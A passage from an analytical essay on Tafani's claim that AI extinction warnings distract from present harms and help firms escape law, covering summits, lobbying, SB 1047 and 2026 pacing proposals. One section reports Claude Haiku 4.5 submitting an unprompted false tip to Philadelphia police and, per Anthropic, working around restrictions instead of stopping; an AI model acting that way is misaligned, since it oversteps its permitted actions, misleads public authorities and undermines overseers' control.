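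The best example of an unbalanced agenda is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had said beforehand that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias and disinformation. That division is reasonable if those processes have enough money and political support, but organisers could give the same explanation if they were setting the problems aside.

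In the United States, however, present harms remained on the policy agenda in the same months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the CAIS statement, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights. But an order can mention a harm without anyone doing much about it, and a bill may never pass.

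Politicians who focus on near-term risks may still overlook Tafani's concerns. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers. But the near-term security risks it named were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, and did not include corporate surveillance or the treatment of data workers. The article objects that both sides of this debate overlook the global South, and that the richer countries' talk of existential risk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". This is close to Tafani's complaint, but it also applies to some people who reject extinction warnings.

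If an agenda has shifted, the cause of the shift still has to be shown. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal link in the distraction argument. For instance, ChatGPT may have caused the surges in both investment and fear, in which case the fear need not have caused the investment. The paper acknowledges that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

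Companies have differing interests in this debate. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also warned that speculative predictions might crowd out more immediate challenges. If a company's interest in a message were enough to discredit it, the distraction argument would be discredited too.

### Whether the two kinds of harm compete

Attention to one danger takes less away from another if the two share causes and remedies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing AI can make other existential risks worse. On this view, someone who fears extinction has a reason to care about present harms even apart from concern for the people who suffer them. The pause letter also makes a point that Tafani could easily make herself. The text that jc posted says that decisions about powerful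 AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

But remedies can conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models. Such limits make sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they may make it harder to inspect AI systems or to break up monopolies. They add that governments pass only so many laws each year. So the answer probably varies by measure. Independent audits, for example, could help with both extinction risk and present harms.

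Tafani does not discuss these experiments or the argument from shared causes in the texts considered here, so her answer has to be inferred. She would probably say that opinion surveys don't measure the kind of distraction she means. In the July 2023 slides, she describes how manufacturers of self-driving cars encouraged a debate about whom a car should choose to hit in an accident, as if the car were a moral agent, instead of the usual questions about safety and control. She calls this distraction, even though people who join that debate may worry about accidents as much as before while asking a different question about them.

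The same could happen with extinction. People might remain just as worried about discrimination but come to see it as a problem of aligning a machine with human values, for engineers to solve, instead of a reason to take a product off the market. This fits the 2025 slides, where Tafani puts "AI safety" beside AI ethics and value alignment as decoys that help companies escape legal regulation. She would presumably distrust shared remedies for the same reason if they were technical.

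She also would not need to think that the people spreading the warnings are insincere. In a message of May 2026, which Enrico (2026) quotes in his reply in *La responsabilità sociale*, she compares belief in AI to a religion in which ordinary believers are misled by a natural human weakness, while the priests seek power or profit.

This answer would reconcile her claim with the survey results but make it harder to test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as persons, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions are distracted. One could repeat the experiments and ask participants whether to ban a discriminatory hiring system, fine the company or improve the software. If headlines about extinction made participants more likely to choose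 improving the software, Tafani would have evidence for the kind of distraction she describes, even if nobody's level of worry had changed.

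## How extinction warnings are said to produce law that favours firms

The third step of Tafani's argument is that extinction warnings help companies by making AI look too new and strange for existing law. Which law officials think applies to a harmful AI system partly determines whether a government bans it, fines its maker or waits for better engineering.

### From a new kind of agent to unenforced law

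Tafani argues in "Sistemi fuori controllo o prodotti fuorilegge?", and more briefly in her 2024 essay, that companies present a system as intelligent and autonomous so that it looks like an agent in its own right instead of an artefact with a manufacturer. Product law seems not to fit such an agent, so people conclude that legislators must write new laws. Legislators never catch up, because the next system arrives before they have dealt with the last. They turn to the industry for advice, and meanwhile companies keep selling products without answering for the damage those products cause.

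Tafani herself connects extinction to this chain in the May 2025 preprint. She writes that white multibillionaires steer public debate towards superintelligence and the risk of extinction, and so suggest that only the very largest companies can be trusted with such a powerful technology. She counts this among the stories in which AI is not a "normal technology" but a unique one, and therefore exists in a legal vacuum.

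Tafani's example is Elon Musk's strawberry-picking machine, which covers the Earth with strawberry fields and wipes out humanity in the process. She quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks the machine behaves like a start-up bent on monopoly. The resemblance may explain why the story appeals to Silicon Valley, but it also lends the fear some support. Tafani calls corporations the only artificial agents that exist, and if they can do great damage by pursuing one goal too hard, a machine might too.

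In her October 2023 slides, *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e politiche pubbliche*, Tafani attributes the problem to doubt about what existing law means, especially where there is no precedent, which companies can exploit. She points to OpenAI's terms of use, which made users responsible for the system's output as well as their own input. She compares this to the town of Catchfools in *Pinocchio*, where a judge jails the puppet for having been robbed.

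The slides also give a good example of existing law applied to an algorithm. In 2021 the regional administrative court of Lazio ruled on an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools. It relied on a 1990 statute on administrative procedure to hold that an authority cannot use a computer to escape its duty to give reasons. American regulators also used existing law. Zakrzewski (2023), in *The FTC is investigating whether ChatGPT harms consumers*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records to find out whether the company had broken consumer protection law. The commission did not need an AI statute to open the investigation, though an investigation does not establish a breach.

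Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, had already called the idea that "AI is unregulated" a powerful myth that helps companies with no interest in compliance. In April 2023, a subscriber to the Nexa mailing list quoted his speech, and Tafani agreed. She mentioned Replika, a companion chatbot that unlocked some topics only for people who logged in several times a day. She thought the Italian data protection authority had stopped a scam in that case, more than the progress of science.

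### Cultural capture and the legal bubble

Regulatory capture ordinarily works through incentives, such as the prospect of a job in the industry, but cultural capture can influence officials who have been offered nothing. In her article on ethics as a decoy, Tafani describes the industry filling the space between science and the public with its own account of the problem. Regulators then start from that account, and anyone who objects seems backward. In the 2024 essay, she adds that policy can then favour the industry without noticeable protest.

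This last point makes cultural capture hard to test. If a lack of protest is a symptom of capture, general agreement counts as evidence of capture, but people also agree on sensible policies. A fairer test is whether regulators adopt measures that the industry wants and independent experts reject.

In a "legal bubble", a term Tafani takes from Marco Giraudo, a company builds its business on collecting and selling personal data in violation of protected rights. It bets that legislators will change the law before the business fails, and that they will do so in the name of unstoppable innovation. Extinction warnings could help keep the bubble inflated by occupying regulators with future systems while people come to depend on present ones. They could also burst it, since a legislature that thinks a technology might kill everyone has a strong reason not to rescue its makers.

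### Tafani's remedy

Tafani begins by classifying AI systems as things, following the jurist Andrea Bertolini, who argues that the law recognises only persons and things. An AI system on the market is therefore a product, and makers of dangerous products are responsible for them.

Tafani also supports Malgieri and Pasquale's presumption of illegality for high-risk systems. Before putting such a system on the market, a company would have to show that it is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its legal basis and purposes are legitimate. At present, trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements and technical complexity obstruct people who want an explanation of an automated decision. Under the presumption, the company would have to justify the decision, not just describe how the system reached it. Tafani opposes allowing predictive optimisation even on these terms. In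 an abstract she posted to the Nexa list, she writes that under the rule of law these systems "should simply be banned".

The presumption is in tension with her complaint about the legal vacuum, because a legislature would have to enact it. Malgieri was also seeking new law when Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani (2023), in *Norma UE su AI, "appello urgente per una solida valutazione d'impatto"*, published an appeal with 100 signatories for the AI Act to require a solid assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights. Tafani can reply that such measures only enforce rights people already have, and that she objects to suspending the old law while waiting for the new. I think that reply works, but in making it she would concede that existing law is not enough on its own.

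It also brings her closer to some of the people she criticises. Malgieri and Pasquale called the 2024 version of their article "Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence", and Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme in May 2023. Altman's critics objected that licences would protect large companies from smaller rivals, which would find the paperwork harder to afford, and the same objection could be made to the presumption of illegality.

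### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed a group of such incidents on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of them Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

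On a product-liability reading, Anthropic is responsible because it connected unreliable software to public websites and failed to watch it. Talk of what Claude "decided" obscures that responsibility. The case also fits Tafani's complaint that companies test unsafe models on the public.

On a loss-of-control reading, the important facts are that Anthropic did not intend the tip and that nobody noticed it for two months. A spam report does little harm, but a more capable system that acted unprompted and went unnoticed for as long could do a great deal of harm.

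I don't think these readings conflict. The first is about who must answer for the tip, and the second is about whether anybody could have prevented it. A company that cannot control its software is all the more responsible if it connects that software to the internet. The readings would conflict only if Anthropic used its lack of control as an excuse. Tafani's title presents "systems out of control" and "outlaw products" as alternatives, but she writes that nominal human supervision legitimises systems that remain out of control.

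The case also shows gaps in Tafani's remedy. Product liability compensates people for damage, and the tip seems to have caused hardly any. The crime of making a false report usually requires someone who knows the report is false, and perhaps nobody did. This is the kind of legal doubt that Tafani describes, and a court could resolve it. But she presents the presumption of illegality as a condition for putting a system on the market, so it would not obviously cover a company's internal use of a model. Liability after the event cannot remedy extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

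### The record in Europe

In the 2025 preprint, Tafani cites Ursula von der Leyen's September 2023 speech, which repeated the CAIS warning. She writes that only a captured regulator such as the European Commission could believe that the political priority is a misaligned artificial mind and the resulting risk of extinction. This is the closest she comes to discussing the CAIS statement, which she does not name.

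AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a fuller version of the charge. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) notes that the Commission did not mention societal collapse among the risks of AI in 2021. Two years later its president did, and within seconds she praised the "voluntary rules" of American AI companies. He says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He argues that while the tobacco industry answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, AI companies point to a larger harm in the future.

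The praise for voluntary rules is what one would expect if Tafani is right. But von der Leyen also used the speech to urge the quick adoption of the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The final Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Commission's 2021 proposal did not. In November 2025, more than two years after the speech, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. It defended the delay on grounds of simplification and competitiveness, so fear of extinction is a poor explanation for it.

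Companies lobbied over the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had told European officials in a 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The version Parliament approved did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for such models, a position that suited the French start-up Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has since said he does not believe in AGI.

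This lobbying is good evidence for Tafani's view that companies bend the law towards self-regulation, but it does little to show that they use extinction warnings to do so, since the message that reached officials was that the models were fairly safe. Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco therefore understates how conventional some of the lobbying was.

### California and the proposals of 2026

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case against the claim that extinction warnings produce law that favours the leading companies. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the CAIS statement a year earlier.

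Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, and the legislature dropped the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So a company advised on the rules and weakened them, as Tafani would expect.

OpenAI's objection fits her argument even better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that frontier models should be regulated at federal level. Congress had passed no such law, so in practice the state would have had to wait for rules that did not exist. The episode suggests that companies may be happy to sign a warning that commits them to nothing and then oppose a bill that acts on it. That is a serious criticism of the companies, but in this case the warning went against their interests.

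The proposals of 2026 would burden the companies more than the CAIS statement did. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

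Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture". Tafani uses the same term for a nearly opposite worry. Sacks's charge usually means that leading companies want rules heavy enough to keep rivals out, while Tafani means that they want to escape rules that already bind them. Amodei's plan could keep rivals out, since large labs can best afford assessments and testing. It would help companies escape existing rules only if legislators treated it as a substitute for data protection, consumer and liability law, which they need not do. Capture also requires a regulator to adopt a proposal for the company's benefit, and here a presidential adviser rejected the proposal.

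In the texts discussed here, Tafani does not comment on SB 1047, Amodei's plan, Sacks's charge or the employees' letter. She would probably notice that Amodei's plan would not change data workers' conditions or surveillance. She would find it harder to explain why companies that want to avoid the law would ask for a government veto over their training runs, though they may expect never to face it.

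### Benefit, motive and truth

Critics often infer a company's motives from its conduct. L'Indipendente's *Anthropic sostiene che il mondo debba avere la possibilità di mettere in pausa l'IA* (2026) is a typical example. It argues that if Anthropic and similar companies were sincerely worried, they would not divert attention from current problems or lobby to strip AI laws of substance, and could simply choose not to build the systems.

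This is a better argument than pointing out that warnings are profitable. Evidence should change our view of someone's sincerity only if it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. In odds form:

odds of insincerity after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if insincere ÷ probability if sincere)

A warning about a powerful product may be good publicity whether or not the executive giving it believes it. If so, sincere and insincere executives are about equally likely to give one, and the warning does not change the odds that an executive is insincere. Opposition to a law that would act on the warning can change those odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of insincere executives would oppose such a law, as would 40% of sincere ones, who might think it badly drafted. An executive's opposition would then double the odds of insincerity. On this reasoning,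 opposition to SB 1047 counts against OpenAI and Google, and a serious effort to pass Amodei's plan would count in Anthropic's favour.

A company's continued work on AI systems is weaker evidence that its warnings are insincere than it seems, because someone can sincerely think a technology dangerous and still build it, believing that less careful rivals would otherwise build it first. Tafani regards "if we don't do it, someone else will" as one of the industry's own stories, because it presents a choice as inevitable. She is right that the belief is convenient, and a company that holds it has good reason to support rules that would also bind its rivals.

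Even proof that the warning was insincere would not show that it is false. Bad motives matter when a person's word is our only reason to believe something, because they remove that reason. But they do not affect the other reasons to believe the warning, which include the arguments of academics with no AI to sell and the behaviour of AI systems.

Tafani could drop the question of motive altogether. In the 2025 preprint she applies the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does to predictive optimisation. If she applied it to extinction warnings, only their effects on the law would matter. She would then have to show those effects, and the evidence from Brussels and Sacramento that companies weakened rules is much clearer than the evidence that extinction warnings helped them do it.

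Tafani's claim that only a captured regulator could prioritise the risk of extinction is wrong, since a regulator could also reach that view by weighing the evidence. Her legal conclusions still hold because they don't depend on anyone's motives. Even if every signatory was sincere and correct, the companies would still be bound by data protection and consumer law, and Anthropic would still be responsible for the tip.
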